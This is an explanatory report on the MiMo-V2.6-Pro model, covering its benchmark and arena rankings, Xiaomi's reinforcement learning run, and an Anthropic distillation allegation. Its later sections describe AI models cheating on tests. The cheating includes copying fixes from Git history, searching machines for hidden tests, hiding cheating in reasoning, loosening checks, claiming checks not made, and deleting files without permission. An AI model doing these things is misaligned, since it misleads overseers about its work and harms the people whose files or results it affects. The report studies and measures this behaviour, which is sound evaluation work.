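| AA-3D | Interactive 3D | – | 2 | – |
| Design Arena, Website | Users' votes | – | 2 | 4 |
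| Design Arena, Web Apps | Users' votes | – | 2 | 6 |
| Design Arena, Chat | Users' votes | – | 3 | 8 |

### Code that a maintainer would accept

Many coding tests count a task as solved if the model's code passes a set of test programs, but code can pass and still be too clumsy for the project's maintainers to accept. Cognition designed FrontierCode to measure this difference. The model receives a copy of an open-source project and a description of one problem to solve on its own. Hidden tests then check the change, and a grader applies criteria written by maintainers. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the criteria cover whether the change works, whether it breaks anything else, and whether the code is clean and follows the project's conventions.

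More than 20 maintainers took part in the original edition, and each task took 40 hours of work, according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*. Cognition acknowledges that such criteria are subjective, so its researchers review every task by hand. It reports that FrontierCode accepts bad solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro, another coding test.

Each attempt's score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets, or zero if it fails any essential criterion. Version 1.1 also gives zero to a model that looked up a solution on the internet. The final score is the average over five attempts at each task. For example, a model whose five attempts earned 90%, 80%, 55%, 0% and 0% would score 45% on that task. MiMo-V2.6-Pro's 45% therefore does not mean that maintainers would accept 45% of its changes.

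FrontierCode 1.1 has 150 tasks, and Cognition reports a separate score for the hardest 100, called Main. LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main* lists 18 models with scores from 31.8 to 54.6, led by Claude Opus 5.5. MiMo-V2.6-Pro's 45% would be in the upper half of that range, almost ten points below the top score, if it is also for Main. It is unclear from press coverage of Xiaomi's announcement whether it is. If the score is for all 150 tasks, it is a weaker result, because the other 50 are easier.

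Arena tested 21 combinations of models and the programs that run them as agents. It found that the choice of program can change the cost considerably even when success rates are similar. MiMo-V2.6-Pro's cost of $0.18 per task therefore depends partly on the program that Artificial Analysis used.

With 100 tasks, a 45% score could have a sampling error of up to five percentage points, so a narrow lead over another open-weight model would mean little. Epoch AI takes the figures in its FrontierCode chart from Cognition, so the chart is not a second measurement.

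The first place still adds information that the index score lacks, because both coding tests in version 4.3.2 check only whether programs give the right results, and FrontierCode 2.0 wasn't added to the index until version 5.0.

### Security flaws and 3D scenes

The Cyber Index covers tasks such as finding and repairing software vulnerabilities. MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 56, the highest of any open-weight model, but the size of its lead is unknown without its rivals' scores. Although 3D games and objects were a main part of Xiaomi's launch demonstrations, the model came second to another open-weight model on AA-3D, which tests interactive 3D work. The size of that gap is also unknown.

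### How Agent Arena ranks models

Agent Arena tests models on work that people bring to Arena's website rather than on a fixed set of tasks. Arena assigns a model to each session at random, so a model can't score well merely because its users bring easier work. In one week around the ranking's launch in June, Arena recorded 160,480 tasks. Writing code was the largest category, at 17.5%, followed by research, planning, and work with images and video. Models used tools an average of 16.5 times per session.

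Arena originally combined five signals. Three came from users: whether they clicked a button to approve the result, whether they praised the model more than they complained, and whether they accepted its corrections after it made a mistake. The other two came from the computer: how quickly the model recovered from command-line errors, and whether it tried to use tools that did not exist.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes changes made to two of these signals shortly before MiMo-V2.6-Pro joined the ranking. Since 30 September, one signal has also given models credit for getting things right without a correction. Since 12 October, the command-line signal has measured how often a model makes errors instead of how quickly it recovers from them. Previously, a model that made no mistakes earned no credit on either.

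For each signal, Arena calculates a model's effect as follows:

effect = average outcome with this model − average outcome across all models

The average of these effects is the model's "net improvement". A positive number means that sessions went better than they would have with a model picked at random. If Arena adds several strong models, that baseline rises and the other models' net improvements fall, even if their work stays the same.

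The table shows figures from Arena's *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks*, which dates from after 19 October.

| Model | Weights | Net improvement | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Proprietary | +20.35% | $6.17 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Proprietary | +15.15% | $4.12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Proprietary | +13.72% | $0.75 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | Open | +5.13% | $0.19 |
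| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Open | +3.74% | $0.12 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Proprietary | +2.86% | $0.08 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | Open | +2.54% | $0.06 |

Every model in the table did better than all the cheaper ones, so the table appears to include only the Pareto frontier. It may omit models that did better than MiMo-V2.6-Pro but no better than some cheaper model.

MiMo-V2.6-Pro joined Agent Arena on 15 October, the day of Xiaomi's announcement. GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8 Max and the September version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash were already there, so it took first place against much the same open-weight rivals as on the index. Arena added DeepSeek's update on 19 October. If the update led from the start, Xiaomi's first place lasted four days.

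Neither lead is secure. Arena counted 128,244 sessions in the June week, or about 2,600 per model if split evenly among 50 models. Even if every session gave a clear yes or no on a signal, that signal's standard error after a week would be about one percentage point. Averaging five signals reduces the error, but many users never click a button or correct the model, which increases it. So the order of two models 1.4 points apart could easily change after the first week or two.

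GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the best proprietary models, was ten points ahead of MiMo-V2.6-Pro at about six times the cost. MiMo-V2.6-Flash cost half as much as Pro and was only 1.2 points behind it.

### Votes on designs

Two days after the release, 新智元 reported MiMo-V2.6-Pro's ranks on Design Arena. In the Website category, it was fourth overall, ahead of Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It also ranked above these three in Web Apps, where models build applications as agents. Kimi K3 ranked below it there too, so the open-weight model in first place was not Kimi K3. In Chat, the broader category that includes Website, it ranked above Claude Opus 5 but below two open-weight models. These early ranks were probably based on few votes.

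The results for Claude Opus 5 are the opposite of those on the index, where it was 4.4 points ahead of MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The two rankings measure different things. A person comparing two web pages can see at once which looks better and is easier to use, without predefined criteria. The index gives these qualities little weight, mainly through the presentation part of AA-Briefcase. But a voter looking at an attractive page may miss a calculation error or security flaw that a test program would catch.

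*Computer Agent Arena* studied this difference using 2,201 votes on 12 agents that operate a computer. Users' votes ranked the agents very differently from fixed tests. Users still cared most about whether the agent did the task correctly. When two agents completed about as much, users preferred the one that communicated with them and corrected its own mistakes. AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA don't measure how well a model communicates with users, because the model cannot ask the user anything.

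Votes also avoid a weakness of the index's judge models. Arena found that language models acting as judges preferred their own answers 70% more often than people did. This bias could lower MiMo-V2.6-Pro's score relative to models from the companies that supply the index's judges, but the index uses a panel of three judges, so the bias is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 4.4 points.

Arena found that users voting during ordinary chats favoured the answer on the left, as well as models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. It now corrects for both biases. In July, it also introduced a ranking based on both factual accuracy and users' preferences.

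### Safety

The score of 46 contains no safety measure. Artificial Analysis tests refusals separately, in its Safety Index.

Arena's Alignment Index, introduced on 8 October, measures whether an agent behaves honestly and stays within its instructions. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) lists its three signals as unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion, which means presenting unfinished work as finished. The first edition covered 27 models and 90,000 sessions. Arena found that even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks they had not made. MiMo-V2.6-Pro joined Agent Arena a week after the index was introduced, so the first edition probably did not include it. Grok 4.7, which tied with it on the Intelligence Index, was among the highest-scoring models.

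The Cyber Index measures skill, so it can't replace a safety test. Skill at finding vulnerabilities helps both defenders and attackers. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that publishing the weights of a model with strong cyber abilities creates a lasting risk of misuse, because nobody can withdraw the copies. It describes the gap between open-weight and proprietary models as time for defenders to prepare. A new open-weight leader in cyber skill shortens that time unless proprietary models have advanced just as far.

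### Agreement with the index

The other tests support the index's finding that MiMo-V2.6-Pro was one of the strongest open-weight models in the autumn of 2026. It was among the top three open-weight models in every ranking in the first table, across coding, security, office work and design. The tests give less support to the claim that it was the best, since at least one open-weight model beat it on AA-3D and in all three Design Arena categories.

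Xiaomi also chose which results to publicise. If three equally strong models took the same 12 tests, each would come first on about four, and each company could truthfully announce four first places. By 15 October, Arena had also added MiMo-V2.6-Pro to three rankings based on votes, for building websites, understanding images and turning images into websites. None of these was among Xiaomi's four results. Xiaomi did include AA-3D, where the model came second, which makes the selection somewhat less one-sided.

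The evidence conflicts most on how the model compares with proprietary ones. Design Arena's voters preferred its websites to those of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but Agent Arena's results favour those two models. On 13 August, Arena (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a net improvement of 12.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 10.9%, in a ranking of 49 models. Arena had added about 30 more by 19 October. Even if these were ten points better than the old average, they would have raised the average by less than four points, leaving both proprietary models well ahead of MiMo-V2.6-Pro's 3.7%. This estimate is rough because Arena also changed two signals between those dates, but it agrees with the index and casts doubt on 新智元's statement that the model matches these two on most agent tests.

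The sources agree most closely on cost. Xiaomi reported about $0.11 per task on Agent Arena, and Arena later listed $0.12. Both figures are close to the $0.13 on the index, although the tasks and averaging methods differ. The model was also on Agent Arena's Pareto frontier, and it stayed there even after DeepSeek's update overtook it.

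## Whether the model looks up answers instead of solving tasks

In October 2026, a news aggregator reported that, according to the testing company Vals AI, MiMo had found the answer in the task's Git history in about two thirds of coding tasks. Git, the standard program for recording changes to software, keeps the versions of a project that its developers have saved. If the report is accurate, many of MiMo's coding successes may have come from copying.

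CMLKevin and Sun (2026) give a different account in the later *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*. They write that two thirds of the MiMo-V2.6 training tasks that Xiaomi published had leaks in their Git logs, and they link to a Vals AI post about reward hacking in MiMo. In their account, the figure counts tasks used for training, not for measuring ability, in which the answer was available, whether or not the model used it.

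The shared figure suggests that both accounts are based on the same work. The second is more specific, because it names the model series and the material, but its sources, CMLKevin and Sun, have an interest in the matter because they want to audit such tasks for Chinese AI companies and are looking for partners and donations. Neither account shows which benchmark MiMo cheated on, if any, whether its rivals did the same, or how Xiaomi responded. The finding is a good reason to examine MiMo's coding results, but it is weak evidence that copying raised them.

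### How a project can contain its own solution

Many coding tests use bugs that developers have already fixed. The test maker restores the project to the version just before the fix and asks the model to repair the bug. Git still keeps the later versions unless someone deletes them. A model with a command line can list all the saved versions, find the one whose description matches the bug, and copy the change. The test programs then pass because they were written to check that change.

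The effect on a score depends on how many tasks leak and how often the model takes advantage:

measured score = s + (1 − s) × l × f

Here s is the share of tasks the model can solve by itself, l is the share of the remaining tasks whose answers have leaked, and f is how often the model finds and uses a leaked answer. A model that can solve 40% of the tasks would score 60% if the answers to two thirds of the others had leaked and it found and used half of them. Copying an answer to a task it could have solved anyway doesn't raise its score.

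Testers can prevent this, but it takes several steps. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models unseen problems in an environment from which the answer could not leak, and recorded what they tried. Nearly every model looked for the answer. They searched the project's history for the official fix, then Git's underlying data files, and then the whole machine for a newer copy of the software or the hidden tests. They did this mostly on the hardest problems, and some searched much further than others.

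To block these attempts, a tester has to delete both the labels that point to later versions and the data itself, which may remain on the disk after the labels are gone. The tester also has to remove newer copies of the same software, keep the hidden tests elsewhere until the model has finished, and cut off internet access, because the official fix is usually public. Deleting the entire history is simpler, but it also removes earlier versions, which programmers legitimately use to find out why a piece of code was written.

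Some tests are designed to stop models from looking up answers. In ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, a model receives a program that it can run but not read, and has to write new code that behaves the same way. According to *ProgramBench Vetted*, Vetto's page about a revised edition of the test, the original's intended setup gives the model no source code, Git history or internet access.

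### How training can teach a model to search for answers

If a model can look up the answer to a task during reinforcement learning, it earns the same reward for copying as for solving. Suppose a model attempts a hard task 100 times. In ten attempts it looks up the answer and passes, and in the other 90 it tries to solve the problem and passes three times. Ten of the 13 rewarded attempts used the leaked answer, so training mainly strengthens the habit of looking for leaked answers. NIST, the American standards agency, notes that developers have to design training tasks carefully to prevent this kind of reward hacking.

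Gui argues that models acquired the habit in this way. In the experiment, they kept searching even when there was nothing to find, which fits the explanation but does not link the behaviour to particular training tasks. If CMLKevin and Sun are right about the leaks, MiMo-V2.6-Pro could have learned the same habit from Xiaomi's published tasks. That would also depend on which of those tasks Xiaomi used and whether it removed the leaks or penalised copying during training.

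Xiaomi already knew about the general problem in January, when it published the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) with a short appendix titled "Reward Hacking of SWE-Bench". SWE-Bench is a widely used coding test built from real bug fixes in open-source projects. Xiaomi's training tasks may still be flawed, however. CMLKevin and Sun say that Chinese companies buy unreliable tasks from outside suppliers and assign too few people to check them, partly because managers think slowing development would cost too much.

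### How often other models cheat

Cheating on tests is common among leading models. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat. The models did not reliably admit it when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. Testers therefore have to check each step a model took instead of relying on its own account.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and checked every run for cheating. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. They cheated by searching the internet for published solutions and reading files that contained the answer. All but one model cheated, and in the worst case cheating inflated a model's score fivefold. In earlier audits of the security test Cybench, NIST found cheating in only 0.3% of the logs, and another study found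 it in 3.4% of successful runs.

Kouremetis also told the models not to cheat. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and in four cases an instruction made cheating more frequent, so warning models is less reliable than removing the answers.

In December, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, published cheating rates for 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests agents in 25 scenarios based on ordinary work. The scenarios use 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the grading, crosses a forbidden boundary, or reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one case, an agent that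 had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) also lists open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot AI among the worst. Xiaomi is not listed, so MiMo-V2.6-Pro may have done better or may not have been among the 20 models.

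Grok 4.7, which tied with MiMo-V2.6-Pro on the Intelligence Index, cheated in half of its runs, and the makers of the two closest open-weight rivals, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, also had models near the bottom of the table. So even if MiMo-V2.6-Pro cheats often, it may have gained no advantage over these models. Frequent cheating also doesn't guarantee a high index score. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest cheating rate in the table but scored only 41 on the index in September.

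### Copied answers, remembered answers and practice

A score can overstate a model's ability if the model uses an answer left in the test environment. It can also do so if the model saw the test's questions or answers during training, which researchers call contamination. Contamination can happen unintentionally, because developers train models on huge collections of text from the internet, where many test questions are public. Sealing the test environment does not help, because the information is already in the model's parameters.

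Vetto points out that a model may have read a program's source code in training and still be unable to reconstruct it from the program's behaviour. The company compares this to the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned a fact in one direction often can't recall it in the other. Contamination is a greater danger for questions with short, fixed answers.

Developers can also train a model on tasks that resemble a test without using any of its questions. Artificial Analysis keeps the AA-Briefcase tasks private, for example, but its methodology page shows that it publishes sample data, its instructions to the model and the program that runs the test. A developer could use these to build hundreds of similar office projects. This is not cheating, and it may make the model better at real office work. But the score overstates the model's general ability if the improvement depends on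 features of the test, such as its file formats or the judges' taste in presentations.

Private questions protect against contamination, but a model can still find the answer to a private coding task if the task's Git history contains the fix. A developer can also prepare a model for a private test whose format is public.

### How much of the 46 is exposed

Looking up answers in Git history is almost irrelevant to most of the tests behind the score of 46. Unlike SWE-Bench, none of the ten tests in version 4.3.2 consists mainly of repairing bugs in existing open-source projects. The table shows how a model could reach an answer during each test and whether it could have seen the material in training.

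| Test | Weight | Access to answers during the test | Exposure in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Command line | Public tasks |
| GDPval-AA | 10% | Web search | Public tasks, but no single correct answer |
| SciCode | 10% | No project history to search | Public problems |
| GDP.pdf | 10% | No tools | Public tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 10% | No tools | Public questions |
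| AA-LCR | 5% | No project history to search | Public questions |
| CritPt | 10% | Answers on a separate server | Private answers |
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | No internet | Private tasks |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Simulated applications only | Private tasks |
| AA-Omniscience | 15% | No tools | 90% of questions private |

AA-Briefcase could have had a leak like the one in Git, because tasks in later weeks of a project may come with standard versions of earlier work. Artificial Analysis prevents this by giving the model a separate computer for each week, with only that week's files and the material shared across the project.

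Terminal-Bench 4.0 and GDPval-AA are the most vulnerable to a model looking up answers, because both combine public tasks with search tools. Copying would help on GDPval-AA only if it led to a better document, so Terminal-Bench is the greater concern. CMLKevin and Sun link to Vetto's audit of Terminal-Bench as one example of how easily agents exploit such tasks.

If cheating raised MiMo-V2.6-Pro's Terminal-Bench result by 15 percentage points, the average effect that Kouremetis found on security tasks, it would add 1.5 points to the model's index score, about as much as its lead over GLM-5.3. But GLM-5.3 took the same test, and if it gained as much from cheating, both scores would be too high and their order would stay the same.

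Contamination could affect more of the index. The invented model in the explanation of the index, which scored 44.75, missed 25.5 points on the five public tests other than GDPval-AA. If it had remembered the answers to a tenth of the tasks it failed on those tests, it would have gained about 2.6 points. That could change the order of MiMo-V2.6-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Contamination is a much less plausible explanation for the 20-point gap between MiMo-V2.6-Pro and its predecessor, because 20 points is more than a third of all the points available on the public tests.

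The finding attributed to Vals AI is more directly relevant to MiMo-V2.6-Pro's first place among open-weight models on FrontierCode 1.1, which uses real software projects. Cognition penalises models for looking up solutions on the internet, but it would need a separate safeguard to stop them from copying a fix left in the project's own history.

### Private tests compared with public ones

If contamination had raised MiMo-V2.6-Pro's score, the model should do better against its rivals on public tests than on private ones. Its total alone cannot show this, but with test-by-test results the calculation would be:

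public advantage = (MiMo's lead over a rival on public tests) − (its lead on private tests)

Suppose MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored six percentage points above GLM-5.3 on the public tests and two below it on the private ones. Relative to GLM-5.3, it would be doing eight points better on the public tests. Contamination could explain that, but so could a difference in skills. The public tests include all the programming and most of the science, while the private ones concentrate on office work and factual knowledge, so a model that is unusually good at programming would show the same pattern even if it had never seen the questions.

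A fairer comparison would use public and private questions from the same test, such as AA-Omniscience, which has 600 public questions. For a model that answers about 40% correctly, the difference between its scores on the two groups would have a standard error of about two percentage points, so only a gap of four points or more would be convincing. Such a gap would show contamination only on that test, not on SciCode or Humanity's Last Exam.

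Results from other versions of the index offer weak evidence. When the share of private tests more than doubled between versions 4.1 and 4.3, MiMo-V2.5-Pro lost 38% of its score, compared with 23% for Kimi K3 and 20% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The larger drop may mean that MiMo-V2.5-Pro relied more on public tests, but the new tests were also harder and involved more agent work, and MiMo-V2.5-Pro is Xiaomi's previous model.

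Agent Arena provides better evidence about MiMo-V2.6-Pro itself. Users supply the arena's tasks, so a developer cannot have trained on most of them, and there is usually no stored solution for the model to find. The model's high rank there among open-weight models therefore does not depend on public test questions, although the size of its lead on the index might.

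## How the model was trained, according to Xiaomi and Anthropic

MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46 on the Intelligence Index, 20 points more than its predecessor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro. Both models have 1.02 trillion parameters and 70 layers, according to Doubleword and Xiaomi's technical report, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). Xiaomi credits the improvement mainly to a large reinforcement learning run. Eleven days before V2.6-Pro's release, Anthropic accused Xiaomi of training on the outputs of its Claude models. The two companies sell competing models, so both have an interest in how people explain the score.

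The two MiMo models may share most of their pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. MiMo-V2.5-Pro trained on 27 trillion tokens, according to The Standard's *Xiaomi open sources MiMo V25 Pro model under MIT license topping benchmarks*. Xiaomi says MiMo-V2.6-Pro also trained on 27 trillion tokens of text, then on another 3 trillion tokens of mixed text, images, video and audio. Xiaomi does not say whether it reused the earlier text model.

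Xiaomi's report includes results for both models on three of the ten tests in the index, or on close versions of them.

| Test | Weight | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Index points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 1.5% | 34.9% | 3.3 |
| GDPval-AA | 10% | Elo 1107 | Elo 1673 | 2.8 |
| AutomationBench | 5% | 16.0% | 53.1% | about 1.9 |

These three tests account for about eight of the 20 points. All of them test agent work, which Xiaomi targeted in training. The AutomationBench figure is approximate because Artificial Analysis uses private tasks and its own scoring. The Terminal-Bench result accounts for 1.8 points of MiMo-V2.6-Pro's 2.6-point lead over Grok 4.6 and 1.4 points of its 4.4-point deficit to Claude Opus 5.

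### Most of one large gain came before reinforcement learning

After pretraining, Xiaomi put the model through four more stages:

1. In mid-training, the model learned from a mixture of ordinary data and records of agents at work. Xiaomi also extended its context window to one million tokens.
2. In a short stage of supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate examples of good work.
3. The reinforcement learning run followed.
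4. In a final stage, the model learned from several specialised teacher models, including some for work that is hard to grade automatically, such as developing long games.

Xiaomi published scores from several points in this sequence for DeepSWE v1.1, a test of long programming tasks.

| Model | DeepSWE v1.1 |
|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 19.0 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro before reinforcement learning | 58.4 |
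| MiMo-V2.6-Pro after reinforcement learning | 72.6 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro, final reported result | 71.9 |

The score rose 53.6 points between the April model and the end of reinforcement learning, and 39.4 of those points came before the run began. The test settings may have differed somewhat, but probably not enough to explain a gap that large. Reinforcement learning added 14.2 points, which is substantial but about a quarter of the total. On this test, the data for mid-training and fine-tuning probably mattered more than the run Xiaomi publicised, and Xiaomi says much less about where that data came from.

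The index has no published score for the model before reinforcement learning, so nobody outside Xiaomi can divide the 20 points in the same way. If the proportions were the same as on DeepSWE, reinforcement learning would account for about five of them.

### One step of reinforcement learning

The run had 30 steps, and Xiaomi assembled a batch of 1,568 tasks for each. Across the run, 68% of the tasks were programming, 13% visual design and 12% general tool use, and the rest tested security skills and the use of context. The model attempted each task 16 times, which gave 25,088 attempts per step and about 750,000 in all. Each step used 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens.

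Xiaomi then compared each attempt with the others at the same task:

advantage = the attempt's reward − the average reward of its group

Suppose four of the 16 attempts pass, and a pass earns a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.25, so each pass has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training makes the choices in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. If all 16 attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, so Xiaomi replaces such groups with newly generated ones.

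Some attempts take much longer than others. Across the 25 task sources that Xiaomi measured, the longest average duration was 66 times the shortest. Waiting for the slowest attempts would leave chips idle, so Xiaomi updates the model as soon as it has a full batch of finished attempts. It pauses the unfinished ones, and the updated model continues them.

### What the run cost

Xiaomi says the run cost $2.6 million. ClawBeat's *Xiaomi's affordable flagship AI leads the open models* (2026), which summarises an article in The Decoder, reports that it cost $2.62 million and took under six days. That works out to about $3.50 for each attempt used in training.

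| Part of the run | Share | Cost | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating attempts | 43.8% | $1.15 million | $1.52 |
| Updating the model | 43.5% | $1.14 million | $1.51 |
| Grading | 12.7% | $0.33 million | $0.44 |

The model also made attempts that Xiaomi discarded, so the cost per attempt generated was lower.

The total is plausible. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, $2.62 million would rent about 6,000 chips for six days, and Xiaomi says it used thousands.

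But that sum covers only reinforcement learning. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six operations per active parameter per token, which gives about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations for MiMo-V2.6-Pro. If each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations per second and rented for the same price, pretraining would have cost about $16 million, six times as much as the reinforcement learning. Xiaomi would have paid most of that earlier if it reused the text model from April.

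The $2.6 million also excludes the other training stages, salaries, and building tasks, some of which Xiaomi licensed from data vendors. Xiaomi also spent money on experiments, and it describes another run of the Pro model that went wrong over 20 steps. If those steps were as large as the final run's, they cost about $1.7 million.

On 18 September, three days before the release, TechNode's *Xiaomi livestreams MiMo-V2.6 reinforcement-learning runs* (2026) reported that the company was publicly streaming part of the training of both Pro and Flash. The stream made it harder for Xiaomi to hide a failed run or pick the best of several afterwards, although Xiaomi still measured the scores itself.

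### Grading attempts against each other

If every passing attempt earns the same reward, a model can learn to write clumsy code that happens to pass. Xiaomi therefore added a language model as a grader, which examines all 16 attempts at a programming task together. It can read the project and run more tests. It ranks the passing attempts by criteria such as whether the approach suits the problem, whether the change is as small as possible, and whether the code follows the project's conventions.

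The ranking moves credit from weaker passes to better ones. In the example with four passes, if the grader gives two of them full marks for quality and the other two half marks, some credit moves from the second pair to the first.

| Attempts | Advantage from tests alone | Advantage after ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Two better passes | +0.75 each | +1.00 each |
| Two weaker passes | +0.75 each | +0.50 each |
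| Twelve failures | −0.25 each | −0.25 each |

The credit for passes totals 3 in both columns. If Xiaomi only reduced the credit for weak passes, the penalties for failures would outweigh the rewards, which can make the model's output increasingly random. In practice, Xiaomi also limits how much the credit for better passes can rise.

This method needs both passes and failures in a group. For some tasks that the model usually solved, Xiaomi used another one. An agent studied earlier attempts and wrote criteria for each task, and a grader later scored every new attempt against them:

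reward = test result (0 or 1) × score for the solution × score for the behaviour

An attempt that passes with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 earns 0.72, while a failed attempt still earns nothing. The model can therefore learn from differences between attempts even when all of them pass.

Xiaomi tested the ranking method on the smaller Flash model, using only programming tasks and a batch of 128. The pass rate kept improving through step 52 with the ranking. Without it, the model's attempts quickly grew longer, more of them hit the length limit, and progress became hard to sustain. In separate audits, Xiaomi found that models trained without the ranking increasingly hid errors and loosened checks to get through the tests. These results support the method, but the experiment was much smaller than the final run and used a different model.

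Xiaomi also deducted reward from successful attempts that were much longer than others at the same task. Token use still generally rose during the final run. This may be one reason MiMo-V2.6-Pro costs more per task than its predecessor.

### Why Xiaomi froze the router

Reinforcement learning normally adjusts the router, which assigns tokens to experts, along with the rest of the model. When Xiaomi allowed this in a run of the Pro model, the work became concentrated in fewer experts. In the layer Xiaomi tracked, the busiest expert's load rose from 6 to 16 times the average in 20 steps. The share of experts with less than a tenth of the average load rose from 0.5% to 22%.

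Xiaomi then restored the router's original parameters in the model from step 20 and changed nothing else. The load evened out almost completely, and the benchmark results did not change. The experts therefore still worked, and the problem was in the router. For the final run, Xiaomi kept the router's parameters fixed, and the load stayed even.

The experts run on different chips, so when loads are uneven, a chip with a very busy expert can run out of memory while others are idle. The experiment shows that freezing the router kept training stable, but not that it made the model more capable.

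### Safeguards against reward hacking

Xiaomi had seen earlier versions of MiMo look up solutions instead of working them out. In one task, the model had to fix a bug in the testing program pytest. It installed a newer version of pytest that already contained the fix and read the answer there. In other tasks, it downloaded the repaired file or read the discussion where developers had explained the fix.

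Xiaomi took several measures against this:

- It turned such cases into mid-training examples in which the model recognises its mistake and goes back to the actual task.
- It removed build logs, leftover fixes and later versions of each project from the task environments, and cut off access to the network.
- It had a "hack agent" search for remaining ways to cheat, closed the ones it found, and repeated this until the agent found no more.
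- It reviewed attempts throughout the run. When the grader confirmed that an attempt relied on a leaked answer, Xiaomi counted it as a failure.

Xiaomi reports that confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the run. That could still mean cheating in up to 500 attempts per step, and the true share could be higher because the figure includes only cheating that Xiaomi detected.

The claim that Xiaomi removed later versions from every project's history is hard to reconcile with Vals AI's reported finding that two thirds of the published tasks had leaks in their Git logs. The published tasks may differ from those used in the run, the hack agent may have missed the leaks, or the second-hand account may be wrong.

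Outsiders can examine this because Xiaomi released about 7,000 tasks with their graders: 3,000 in software engineering, 2,000 in web development, and 1,000 each in security and office work. The final run could include up to 47,040 tasks, counting repeats, so the release may be only part of what Xiaomi used.

### Xiaomi's own benchmark results

The table shows some of the results that Xiaomi published for its finished model. It tested rivals with adjustable effort at their highest setting.

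| Test | Kind of work | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Programming | 71.9 | 19.0 | 74.0 | 73.0 |
| ProgramBench | Rebuilding programs | 26.5 | 12.5 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| AutomationBench | Office routines | 53.1 | 16.0 | 50.3 | 45.8 |
| JobBench | Professional work | 62.0 | 25.0 | 65.7 | 45.4 |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operating a computer | 82.0 | – | 83.4 | 83.0 |
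| ExploitBench | Exploiting security flaws | 47.9 | 16.6 | 70.0 | 78.5 |
| MiMo Visual Coding | Visual design in code | 72.3 | – | 70.0 | 73.4 |

Xiaomi's full list includes results for Claude Opus 5 on 14 tests. MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored higher on three, tied on one and scored lower on ten, often by only a few points. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol on eight of 15 tests. By Xiaomi's own figures, MiMo-V2.6-Pro was close to both models on much agent work but well behind them at exploiting security flaws.

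Three of the tests are Xiaomi's own, so outsiders cannot easily check them. Xiaomi also repaired tasks it considered faulty in the security test CyberGym before scoring 94.0 on it, so that result is not comparable with scores on the original.

A more informative experiment tested whether the model's skills carried over to new harnesses, the programs that run a model as an agent. A model trained with only one harness may learn habits that fail in others. Xiaomi trained the model with four simple harnesses and tested it on DeepSWE with three others, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The average score with these three rose from about 50% to 66% during training, so the model had learned something about programming that it could use with unfamiliar harnesses. This matters for the index because Artificial Analysis runs models with its own harnesses.

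### What Anthropic alleges

Anthropic published its allegation on 10 September 2026, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). The allegation concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Companies often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Xiaomi did this openly when it trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B on MiMo's outputs and released it with MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Anthropic objects to large, covert campaigns that use its models without permission.

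Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that Xiaomi saved people's requests to MiMo models and the models' answers. People used the models for conversations and programming, often through services that offer models from many companies. Xiaomi then allegedly replayed these sessions to Claude through intermediaries and more than 1,500 accounts, and kept the results as training data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

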